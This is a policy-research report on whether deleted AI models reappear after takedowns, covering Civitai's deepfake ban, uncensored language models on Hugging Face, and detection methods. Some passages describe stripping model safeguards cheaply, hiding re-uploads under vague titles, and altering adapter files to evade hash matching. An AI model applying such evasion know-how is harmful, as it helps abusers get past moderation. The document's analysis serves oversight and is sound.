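*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Of the 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers examined by hand, 96% depicted women. Not all the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

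Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using a different label. In January 2025, Civitai's data labelled 33,804 adapters as depicting a real person, about 15% of all adapters on the site. The researchers used three language models to identify the people and kept only the cases where the models agreed, which left 8,243 different people.

Both totals are well below the 50,000 that Civitai later deleted, but growth could explain much of the gap. At 2,400 new models a month, there would have been about 44,000 by late May. The ban also covered drawings of film characters that resembled the actor, which uploaders may not have tagged as celebrities.

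Downloads and uploads were both unevenly distributed. The 100 most popular models had 1.43 million downloads, nearly 10% of the total. They averaged about 14,300 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 400. One person had posted 975 of the models, but half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

Hugging Face had few models openly presented as deepfakes at that time. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there in December 2024. They counted only versions of two popular image models, and only versions with at least ten downloads a month. They identified them by name and description, so they would have missed any with a meaningless title.

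### Two rule changes in a month

On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content under pressure from payment processors. It let models of real people stay, but made them harder to find and stopped people from earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

This didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. Around 20 May, Civitai announced that it was losing card processing. 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that from 23 May, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card. Unlike the forum Kiwi Farms, Civitai depended on these sales.

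The full ban followed on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* said the ban was required to continue talks with other payment companies and gave the end of that week as the deadline. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the US law against nonconsensual intimate images, the Take It Down Act, which had been signed a few days earlier. The company said it hoped to allow the banned models again if it could find a way to verify consent.

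Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short period, but other users seem to have lost access almost at once. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes a Telegram channel for AI-generated pornography in which several users urged the others to save as many models as they could. Others replied that the models were already gone. A member of a project to archive the models said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

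The archivists had started earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. Their Discord group had more than 100 members by 27 May and hundreds by July. Some members shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. The weeks of public dispute with the payment companies probably helped them more than the official notice period, which applied only to uploaders. A ban without warning would have left them with only the models people had already downloaded.

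### What the press count supports

Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models with each one's name, former address and hash. The reporter entered this information into an index site the archivists had built, which showed where copies were stored on Hugging Face. The reporter found more than 5,000 of the 50,000 models, or about 10%.

This is a minimum for the reappearance rate. The article doesn't state how many of the 50,000 models the reporter looked up. If the reporter looked up only 20,000, the rate among those was 25%. The search would also have missed copies in chat groups, on other hubs, and on Hugging Face if nobody had added them to the index. The archivists were still uploading models when the article appeared.

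The minimum itself is approximate because Civitai deleted "at least" 50,000 models. If it deleted 60,000, then 5,000 would be about 8%.

The count doesn't separate copies uploaded after a model was deleted from mirrors made beforehand. Some of the copies may have been on Hugging Face before 22 May, since archiving began earlier that month, and the ban wouldn't have caused those uploads. Comparing each copy's upload date with the date the original was deleted would show which copies are re-uploads.

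A tenth is also much less than we would expect if many downloaders reposted models independently. The average celebrity model had 433 downloads. If each downloader had a 1 in 200 chance of reposting it, that model would have an 89% chance of returning. For it to have only a 10% chance, each downloader's chance would have to be about 1 in 4,100. This comparison is rough, because downloads vary widely between models and one person can download a model several times. But it suggests that few downloaders repost anything, unless the search missed most of the copies. The organised archivists probably mattered more than the millions of ordinary downloads.

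The rate per model understates the problem for the people depicted, because several models can depict the same person. If Civitai deleted four models of one woman, and each had an independent 10% chance of reappearing, the chance that at least one came back would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The 10% of models that returned could also have met much more than 10% of the demand if the archivists saved popular models first. With the batch software, though, they may instead have saved whatever they could reach, regardless of popularity.

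### Who could find the copies

On Hugging Face, the archivists gave the copies titles such as "Test model", and nothing on their pages revealed whom they depicted, so a search there for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. On the index site, however, searching for a model's old name brought up sample pictures and links to the copies.

People who knew of the index site could therefore find a deleted model about as easily as before, but it was very hard for everyone else to find. The vague titles also hid the copies from the people the models depicted, and a moderator who opened a copy's page would have seen only a file with no description.

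404 Media didn't measure how many people knew of the index site. The archivists' Discord group had hundreds of members, but people could have heard of the site elsewhere. Even if tens of thousands of people knew of it, they would be a small fraction of Civitai's audience. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024.

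### A study of eight sites

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched Civitai, Hugging Face, five other hubs and an index site for image models that their uploaders advertised for harmful purposes. The index site is probably the one that 404 Media used, because it also directs users to copies on Hugging Face. The researchers took 99 search terms from the hubs' rules and had a language model classify the results. By the end of May 2026 they had 23,947 entries. They report that 40.76% were mirrored across sites and 11.99% remained accessible after bans.

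Under the study's broad definition, a model is harmful if it offers anything that at least one of the seven hubs prohibits or restricts. The collection includes 1,105 entries advertised for sexual content involving minors, but also 9,065 (38%) that may infringe copyright, many of them by drawing characters from films, games or comics. Two of the earliest entries draw Naruto and Pokémon characters. The largest group, 17,499 entries for sexualised poses, doesn't break the rules of Civitai or Hugging Face, according to the study's comparison of their policies.

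Only 935 entries (4%) depict real people. Civitai had deleted most of its deepfake models by then, and the search probably missed many elsewhere because it used general terms for each kind of harm, while the title of a deepfake model is often just a person's name. The researchers checked a sample of their results and found that the language model had also missed some real people, particularly when an uploader had replaced letters with digits.

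The study's main percentages depend on what it divides by:

| Share | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 40.8% | 9,760 of 23,947 | Entries labelled as copies, on all eight sites |
| 9.2% | 1,442 of 15,629 | Entries labelled as copies, without the index site |
| 12.0% | 997 of 8,318 | Index-site entries whose original was gone from Civitai |
| 17.4% | 997 of 5,728 | The same, counting only entries that came from Civitai |

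The first figure is high because it includes the index site. That site lists only models from elsewhere, so all 8,318 of its entries count as mirrored. Without them the share is 9.2%, and more than half of the remaining 1,442 copies are on a single hub.

The 9.2% figure is a share of entries, not of models. The study counts each version and each copy as a separate entry, so a model with copies on three hubs appears four times. It also recognises a copy only if the site labels it as one. Hugging Face doesn't label copies, so none of its entries count as mirrored, although it stores thousands of the archivists' files.

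Wang and colleagues write in their summary that archiving keeps 11.99% of harmful models accessible after bans. That figure is the share of the index site's entries that had disappeared from Civitai, not a share of all the harmful models they found. The 997 models are 4% of the whole collection.

None of these percentages is a share of the models that Civitai removed, so none is a reappearance rate. The 997 models would be about half of the total if Civitai had removed 2,000 models of the kinds in the study, but about 5% if it had removed 20,000. 404 Media's count is smaller and less systematic, but it started from a list of deleted models, so it comes closer to measuring how many reappeared.

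It is also uncertain whether all 997 models can still be downloaded. Each entry on the index site links to a model's page, its file or both. Of the 8,318 entries, 5,764 had at least one direct link to a file. Nearly all of these included a link to Civitai's own storage, and those links may stop working once Civitai deletes the files. Only 2,099 entries linked to a copy on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues describe the 997 models as freely accessible, but don't report trying to download them. They also don't explain how they distinguished models that Civitai had banned from those that uploaders had deleted.

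### Did models move on 24 April?

The study has more entries from April 2025 than from any other month. The index site held 62% of that month's entries, and 79% of those had an upload date of 24 April, the day after Civitai's first rule change. Wang and colleagues call this a sudden, large-scale migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform.

Their percentages imply that at least 580 entries had that date. Civitai's 451 new entries in April can be at most the 38% that weren't on the index site, so the month's total must be at least 1,183. Of that total, 62% were on the index site, and 79% of those is about 580.

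A single bulk import by the index site's operators could produce the same pattern. The site collects models from other hubs automatically or through volunteers, so an entry doesn't mean that the developer posted the model there. The dates come from the site's own data and might record when it added each entry. Developers who were moving their work would probably have taken more than a day, and the archivists 404 Media described didn't organise until May. Also, of the index site's 5,728 models from Civitai, 4,731 were still on Civitai when the researchers checked.

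Civitai's rule change may still have prompted the import, perhaps because the operators expected deletions. But one operator copying a catalogue is very different from hundreds of developers leaving a hub. The researchers could test for an import by comparing the dates with when each model first appeared on Civitai. If models from 2023 and 2024 all had the date 24 April 2025, an import would be the more likely explanation.

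The April date can't be explained by the ban on models of real people, which came four weeks later. The rules of 23 April allowed those models to stay.

Civitai gained 451 new entries in April and 446 in May, so people who uploaded models that the site still allowed don't seem to have left in large numbers. But the study apparently counted only models that were still on the site when it collected its data, up to a year later, so it would have missed any deepfake model uploaded in April and deleted in May.

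### A few hundred accounts

The copies on Hugging Face are concentrated among a small group of users. Wang and colleagues followed the index site's links for 2,099 entries and found 3,820 different files in 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each.

Hugging Face could therefore remove all of these copies by acting against a few hundred users, but it would also delete many other files. One repository held 9,982 files, and the study had identified only 365 of them as harmful. Some of the others may be harmful models that the search terms missed, but many could be lawful. A second repository, under another account, contained files with the same 9,982 names, so deleting only one repository would have left the whole collection online.

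Ordinary users are unlikely to report these repositories. Four in five had no description or an empty one, and only 12% of the repositories with harmful models had Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences. A moderator would have to compare the files with a list of known models to identify them.

The people who keep the copies often didn't make the models, and some developers object to copying. Four developers added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. Anyone who copied a description to a strictly moderated site might trigger its filters, and the developers could search for the phrases to trace copies. These developers wanted to control who distributed their work, so they might not have helped archivists save it.

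Others prepare their own backups. In the study, the descriptions of 2,093 entries linked to the same model on another hub. But nearly half of these links led to Civitai, so they would be useless if Civitai removed the model.

### Whether people used the copies

The ban disrupted at least some users. One prolific maker of nonconsensual images said in the Telegram channel that losing the models had "really" affected them. Maiberg expected the ban to hamper production of such images only temporarily, because the original uploaders could post the models on competing sites. Complaints in one channel and a forecast made five days after the ban don't show how much activity fell.

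Wang and colleagues report that entries on the index site averaged 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. The index site may repeat the totals from the original hubs, since it mainly links to files on other servers and can't easily count their downloads. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the copies are far more popular than the originals. One entry, a general model for sexual images that came from a hub other than Civitai, is listed with 19 million downloads, about a tenth of the site's total.

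Counting downloads on Hugging Face would be more informative, but if a repository holds hundreds of adapters, its total doesn't show which ones people wanted.

The available download figures give only a baseline. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month from the site's launch to the end of 2024. The 197 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face had about 78,000 a month. If the ban ended all the Civitai downloads, the copies on Hugging Face would have replaced a tenth of them by drawing 57,000 downloads a month, or half by drawing 285,000. No figure for the copies is available, so either could be true.

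Some people also use these models without downloading them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the entries in the catalogues of two companies that sell online access to image models, including 151 models of real people. They traced 1,517 of the 3,930 to the index site, but they matched models by name and identifier, and the companies may have obtained them directly from Civitai. The companies don't publish usage figures.

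### New models and paid requests

Training a replacement for a deleted adapter may take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The ban removes the most popular place to share the new adapter, but it doesn't prevent anyone from training one.

The ban is harder to enforce for models of people who aren't famous. Maiberg pointed out that automated systems can't recognise an unknown person, so Civitai may not realise that a new model depicts someone real. The ban may therefore give the least protection to the women who are least able to search for models of themselves.

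There are only poor estimates of how many deepfake models have appeared since the ban. An updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with abusive models. The search returned more than 29,000 results, mostly on Civitai. But several of the terms are ordinary words, and the paper warns that a match doesn't show what a model is for. The total also includes models from before the ban, so it doesn't measure the rate of new uploads.

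Civitai's market for paid requests is an earlier example of a weakly enforced ban. Users could post a "bounty" for a model or image and pay whoever made it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 (7%) that asked for depictions of a real person, 289 of them of women. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, 86% of the deepfake requests involved adapters, which people could reuse to make any number of images. The average payment was only about $5 or $6.

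Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of them, but requests continued. The company seems to have known about most of the 323 requests, because 84% displayed its standard notice about depicting real people. The notice may have appeared because requesters declared that the subject was real, so Civitai may not have been able to detect such requests automatically. But it could have removed the ones it had already marked.

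Ghosh and colleagues say that deepfake bounties were still on the site when they wrote the paper. These could be old requests that Civitai never deleted, and the team's data end four months before the wider ban, so the paper can't show whether people posted fewer requests after May 2025. It also doesn't compare the monthly number of deepfake requests before and after August 2024, which would have helped show whether the first ban had any effect.

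Requests can also move off the site. Wang and colleagues linked 668 models on three sites to one commissioning operation, mostly because their descriptions pointed to the same two online documents, a form for requesting new models and a list of 914 completed commissions. The operation dealt mainly in pornography and copyrighted characters, but a person who wanted a deepfake model could commission one the same way. Civitai can ban the models and remove the links, but it can't delete the documents because another company hosts them.

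### What Hugging Face removed later

Hugging Face removed some of the deepfake models that journalists reported in July 2025. Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that, almost a year later, most of the users it had identified still had accounts. Some or all of their content was gone, so Hugging Face had evidently removed more than a few files. But the site still hosted many other tools for making deepfake pornography of famous women.

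Kamachee and colleagues write that some of the models from Civitai stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests. They cite 404 Media, but its article came out only about two months after the ban, and the unanswered requests it described were for comment, not removal. The five-month figure seems to come from a separate report in Transformer about a model that someone had posted to Hugging Face before the ban.

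In Wang and colleagues' data, which run to May 2026, the index site still listed Hugging Face copies of 2,099 harmful models. 404 Media had found 5,000, but the lower count doesn't mean that Hugging Face had removed the rest, because the later search included many kinds of model and probably missed most of those named after real people. Checking the original list of 50,000 deleted models again would show how many of the first 5,000 copies were gone and how many new ones had been added.

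## Language models: single removals and counts of copies

People who want a language model that doesn't refuse requests can often choose among many, unlike people who want a deepfake model of one particular person. Copies of the best-known removed models were public within weeks at most, and sometimes before anyone tried to remove them. Researchers have counted copies of the thousands of lesser-known uncensored models but haven't checked how many outlast a takedown. That number may matter less than it did for deepfakes, because people can make an equivalent model from a public one.

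### Three models that came back

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days but left the model's page up with a notice. A copy reached the Internet Archive, apparently the same month. In 2023, the instructions for a popular program for running language models at home still included directions for getting GPT-4chan elsewhere. Some people evidently still wanted the model, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

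Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan as a torrent. Meta sent copyright notices, including one to GitHub about a script that downloaded the weights. The leaked files were public before Meta sent any notice, so the return time was zero. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops, and a converted copy stayed on Hugging Face for months. In July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, which gave most people little reason to look for the leaked one.

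The third model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is an image model that Runway, a video software company, published in 2022. Runway deleted it from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without a public explanation, and no complaint about harm is publicly known to have prompted the deletion. Programs that fetched the model by name stopped working. The licence allowed redistribution, and within days volunteers had posted a copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face changed its own documentation to point to a copy, which has had more than a million downloads in some months. People with adapters made for this model needed the same weights and couldn't simply switch to a newer model.

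In each of these three cases, many people wanted a particular model and heard that it was gone. When a hub deletes an obscure model that nobody has saved, the deletion goes unreported, so these cases can't give a typical reappearance rate.

Hugging Face has also deleted models while leaving close equivalents online. 404 Media identified two deleted models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Hugging Face had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. A co-founder who removed one of the models said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the singing models of Joe Biden that stayed up. It isn't known whether anyone reposted the Xi models, but someone with recordings of his speeches could probably train another.

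### The cyberattack model removed in October 2026

When Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, several close substitutes stayed on the hub. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator had another GLM-5.3 version, which the creator said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The creator also advertised an unrestricted version of another model, Kimi K3.1. A different developer offered a GLM-5.3 derivative for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. In July the hub had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags marking them as uncensored.

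Nobody seems to have published a search for copies of the removed version. According to *LibreAGI*, every repository listed in the public catalogue of the members-only BitTorrent tracker was still on Hugging Face in December, so the removed version was not among them. Copies may exist on private disks or other hubs. An investigator with the exact hashes could search for identical files but would miss quantised copies, which would have different hashes.

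Even if no copy survives, attackers can still download the original GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. It also reports that the same techniques failed against safeguarded models from Anthropic, which employs the researchers and sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

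Vonk (2026) gives more of the results in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the team's analysis. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous, succeeded in 56. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

So the public model already had the skill to write exploits, and the removed version mainly saved attackers the work of getting past its safeguards. Having to do that work still stops some people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees this as different from giving everyone the result. The takedown also removed a page that directed people looking for an attack tool to the right file.

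### How many copies there are

The most detailed count of copies comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026). 10a Labs, a security research company, searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms and also checked every upload from 15 prolific producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

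The search found 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Most of the copies were quantised versions for ordinary computers.

One producer raises the average considerably. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of its 192 models, or 9.4 per model. That leaves about 6,364 copies of the other 3,279 originals, or 1.9 per model.

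Even so, a typical model may not have two copies. If copies were spread over those 3,279 models at random, the share with no copy would be e^−1.94, or about 14%. The actual share is probably higher, because people tend to copy popular models. The average would still be 1.9 if half of the originals had no copies and the other half had 3.9 each. 10a Labs gives only averages, but the share with no copies is more useful for judging takedowns, because deleting one of those originals would leave no compressed copy on the hub.

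Most of the copies come from far fewer accounts than most of the originals do. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. Three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone had posted 36%. It takes requests from users and had about 3,000 public discussions. The third-largest converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones make up only 6% of its output.

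### Whether deleting originals reduces supply

10a Labs concludes that removing producers' models "does not meaningfully reduce availability". That is true if the hub deletes only the producer's repository. But 10a Labs counted the copies while they were all still available, so its figures don't measure how many would survive a takedown that also targeted the copies.

All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face, which could delete them along with the originals. 10a Labs traced about 1,800 copies to one producer's models, so Hugging Face could presumably do the same. The average of 2.4 therefore suggests how many more repositories a thorough takedown would have to cover, not how many would escape it. 10a Labs says copies also persist on the model service Ollama, but it didn't count them.

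An account called Triangle104 had posted 936 of the copies, 11% of the total, but its profile and models were gone from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published. The company writes that these copies "continue to persist" elsewhere but gives no count. It also doesn't establish whether Hugging Face banned the account or the owner closed it.

If nothing replaced those 936 files, the average number of compressed copies per original on the hub fell from 2.35 to 2.08. The removals may have made few models unavailable, because Triangle104 copied other people's work. The originals may still have been up, and other accounts may have copied the same ones. Researchers could settle this by checking how many of the 936 models still had an original or another copy online.

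New uploads would also have replaced the lost files quickly, at least in number. In early 2026 the hub was gaining roughly 900 to 1,100 uncensored models a month.

### Two other counts

Two earlier studies also counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with models and training datasets whose status they knew, then trained a program to classify other models by their descriptions and by the models and datasets they were built from. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relied on search terms.

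| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data run to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 75% | Over half | 66% |
| Recorded downloads | About 179 million | 43 million | Not counted |

These totals don't show a trend, because each study defined "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody had removed any. The most downloaded model in their count is the ordinary version of Mistral-7B, with 20 million downloads. The top ten, most of them general-purpose models, account for about 47% of the downloads they counted. GPT-J, the public model that Kilcher used to make GPT-4chan, is among the ten, with 5.9 million. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also match some models with their safeguards intact. The 10a Labs figure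 includes 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

The 43 million downloads Sokhansanj reports are only slightly more than the 38 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads also don't equal users, since someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it every time. Download figures were missing for about 10% of the repositories.

Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. The largest host, which is also the largest copier in 10a Labs' count, had 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads. Sokhansanj's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but this must be a mistake, because the top 5% would be about 65 accounts and the top 20 alone received 85.8%. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also describes the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

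Both studies tested whether the models answer harmful requests. The 20 modified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues found that quantised (compressed) models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they were made from. They tested only about a dozen quantised models, but the result suggests that a quantised copy is nearly as useful for harmful purposes as the model it was made from.

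### Copies on other hubs

Lin and colleagues also searched five other hubs for the same authors and model names and found 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33%). Most were on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG (2,473) and ModelScope (1,670). Some models were on more than one hub.

This count measures mirrors, not returns after a takedown. The team matched names without comparing files, and its definition was broad enough to include some ordinary models. These may be especially common among the matches on ModelScope because, according to Sokhansanj, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

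Many of the copies exist because smaller hubs import models from Hugging Face to fill out their catalogues, much as universities mirror PyPI. These copies could outlast a takedown if the hubs don't also copy deletions. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to all six hubs. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services, but the study doesn't report what they removed.

The study may also overstate how much Hugging Face itself had done. It treats the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", present on 16.5% of the models, as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged them for breaking its policy, but uploaders can add that label themselves.

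### Where software gets its models

People may not use most of the thousands of copies on a hub. 10a Labs looked for signs of use on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that included or recommended an uncensored model. One model family, Dolphin, powered 30% of them. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Ollama offers Dolphin in its main catalogue, so a developer can install it with a single command. If Hugging Face, the largest hub, deleted every Dolphin repository, applications that fetch the model from Ollama would keep working. The takedown could therefore miss the copy that most of this software depends on.

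New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before a surge in new uncensored models. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation drives use more than the number of models does. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but interest in all kinds of AI applications was probably growing too.

GitHub projects are also a weak measure of harm. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (about 11,600 in total), so many may have had few users. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, again without a human check.

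Some people use uncensored models through a website without downloading the weights. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 such websites, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. But Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to many companies' models.

Some models are available both through a hosted service and as downloads. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored one from Dolphin's creator. Other people had since posted 73 compressed versions on Hugging Face, and these would stay up if Venice.ai withdrew its service.

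### Sites that promise permanent copies

Some peer-to-peer projects claim to protect models from takedowns altogether. One is Pirate Face, whose home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, advertises links that "can never be taken down". An illustration on the page shows 1,240 people still sharing a model that is gone from Hugging Face.

The page's own list of trending models appears to show how many people are sharing eight of them, and the number is never higher than nine. Three of the eight, including a file of 765 gigabytes, have only one sharer. A small model for comparing sentences has seven, although its listing also appears to show 252 million downloads. Few people have a reason to share a model that they can get quickly from Hugging Face, so more might volunteer after a takedown. But if Hugging Face has deleted a model and the only person sharing it stops, nobody can use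 the link to download it.

The operators of the members-only tracker make a similar promise. Their slogan is that open models should outlast whoever hosts them, and they claim that anyone could rebuild the network from the public catalogue if the site closed. PyTorchKR confirmed that the catalogue contains the necessary information, but couldn't confirm that members were sharing the files. The catalogue doesn't show how many copies of each model exist. The site seems to be new, since the Internet Archive first recorded it on 1 November 2026.

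Pirate Face accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, and the tracker accepts only files that match a public repository there, so under their present rules neither project can add a model that Hugging Face has already deleted. They can preserve models that members expect to lose, but they would probably miss an obscure model that was taken down unexpectedly. As of 1 December, no takedown had tested the tracker's copies.

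### Making an equivalent model

People can sometimes do the same things after a model is removed, even if that model never reappears. Uncensored language models are usually made from ordinary public ones. As long as the public model is available, somebody can make another uncensored version, and a search for copies of the deleted file would not find it. A study might therefore report a reappearance rate of zero when users could still do almost everything they could before.

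Suppose a removed file has a 10% chance of reappearing within a month, and an equivalent has a 90% chance of being published in that time. If the two are independent, users have a 1 − (0.9 × 0.1), or 91%, chance of being able to get at least one of them. Preventing every re-upload would lower that chance only to 90%.

These percentages are invented, but new uncensored models appear quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and 338 a month afterwards. At the later rate, producers together publish as many originals in about 17 days as the most copied producer had published in total.

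The increase followed the release of a free tool that automates the work. The tool accounted for a little over half of new originals, so people using other methods were publishing about 155 a month, well above the earlier total. Easier production therefore explains only part of the increase. More public models to start from and more demand may also have contributed.

Removing a model's safeguards costs little. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, using technology available in 2024. Even $1,200 for GLM-5.3 is a small sum for a criminal group, and only one person has to pay it if they share the result.

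However, not every new model is a good substitute. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and fewer people can modify one as large as GLM-5.2. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion weights, about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's size or less. Some models may also be harder to modify. The share of uncensored models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, and Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, though developers might equally have lost interest in Phi for other reasons.

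Whether users can switch to another model also depends on what they want. In March 2023, hobbyists couldn't make anything like LLaMA, so they needed the leaked weights. Owners of adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 likewise had no substitute. Someone who wants a chatbot to write malware can use any sufficiently capable model that will answer.

To prevent substitution, a hub would have to remove the public model as well. That would affect many lawful users, and Fasano and colleagues point out that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people defend their systems. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could still make an uncensored version and post it elsewhere.

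## Measures meant to stop models from reappearing

After deleting a harmful model, a hub can try to block new copies at upload, act against the accounts that hold most of the copies, or shut down the demos that let people use the model without downloading it. The law may require some of these measures. None of them erases the copies on private disks, so they can only work by making public copies rarer or harder to find.

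### Matching exact hashes

A hub can keep the hashes of the files it has deleted and check every new upload against them. Two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that someone is reposting a deleted file, even under a new name.

Hash matching would suit the deepfake models that archivists copied from Civitai to Hugging Face under titles such as "Test model". Civitai publishes the hashes of the models it hosts, and 404 Media used a list that included these hashes to trace more than 5,000 copies. Hugging Face could compare the hashes of Civitai's deleted models with those of its own files without opening any of the files.

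Hugging Face already calculates a SHA-256 hash for each large file and displays it on the file's page, so it could recognize exact copies of files it has removed. In 2025 the company also began moving to Xet, a storage system designed to save space and upload time by cutting files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and storing identical chunks only once. It isn't publicly known whether the company uses matching hashes or chunks to block models it has removed.

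Comparing chunks would catch some copies that a hash of the whole file misses. If somebody edits the description at the start of a 150-megabyte adapter file, the file's hash will no longer match the original's, but all except one or two of its roughly 2,300 chunks still will.

Neither method detects a newly quantised copy or a merge of two models, because quantising and merging both rewrite nearly every number in the file. Someone can also change nearly all of an adapter's file without changing how the adapter works. The adapter's correction to each layer is BA, the product of two small tables, so doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the correction unchanged. A hub could compare the products instead of the files, but it would have to compute them for every adapter.

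The benefit of hash matching therefore depends on how many re-uploads are identical to the original. In the earlier model, a searcher had a 76% chance of finding a copy at a random moment if there were five re-uploads a week and each stayed online for two days. Blocking three of the five at upload would lower that chance to 44%. If the blocked uploaders then altered their files and tried again, it would return to 76%.

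Nobody seems to have measured what share of re-uploads are identical copies. The share is probably high for the Civitai adapters, which archivists copied in batches, and probably lower for uncensored language models, because different people quantise the same model in different ways. Each quantised version needs its own entry on the list.

Hubs would have to share their lists of model hashes to stop a model from moving between them. Social media companies already do this for intimate pictures through StopNCII, a British-run service that computes a hash on the victim's own device, so the picture never leaves it. Such a list would contain no weights, but hubs would have reason to keep it confidential, because archivists could use it to learn which of their copies to alter or hide.

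### Recognising related models from their weights

Retraining or quantising a model changes its weights, but many stay close to their original values. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing models' origins, counts at least ten papers since 2024 that found signs of the parent model after such changes. A hub can't rely on uploaders to declare a model's parent, because the Hugging Face field for it is optional and nobody verifies the entries.

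*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for comparing two models using only their weights. Training gives models of the same general design some structure in common even if they have no shared ancestor, so a simple comparison would make unrelated models look related. The method removes this common structure and compares what is left across the models' layers.

In tests on GPT-2 and another small type of network, the method separated retrained, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores as more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1.0 means the two groups' scores didn't overlap. A moderator would have to choose a cut-off and apply it to models outside the test, and the AUROC doesn't measure how often that would lead to errors.

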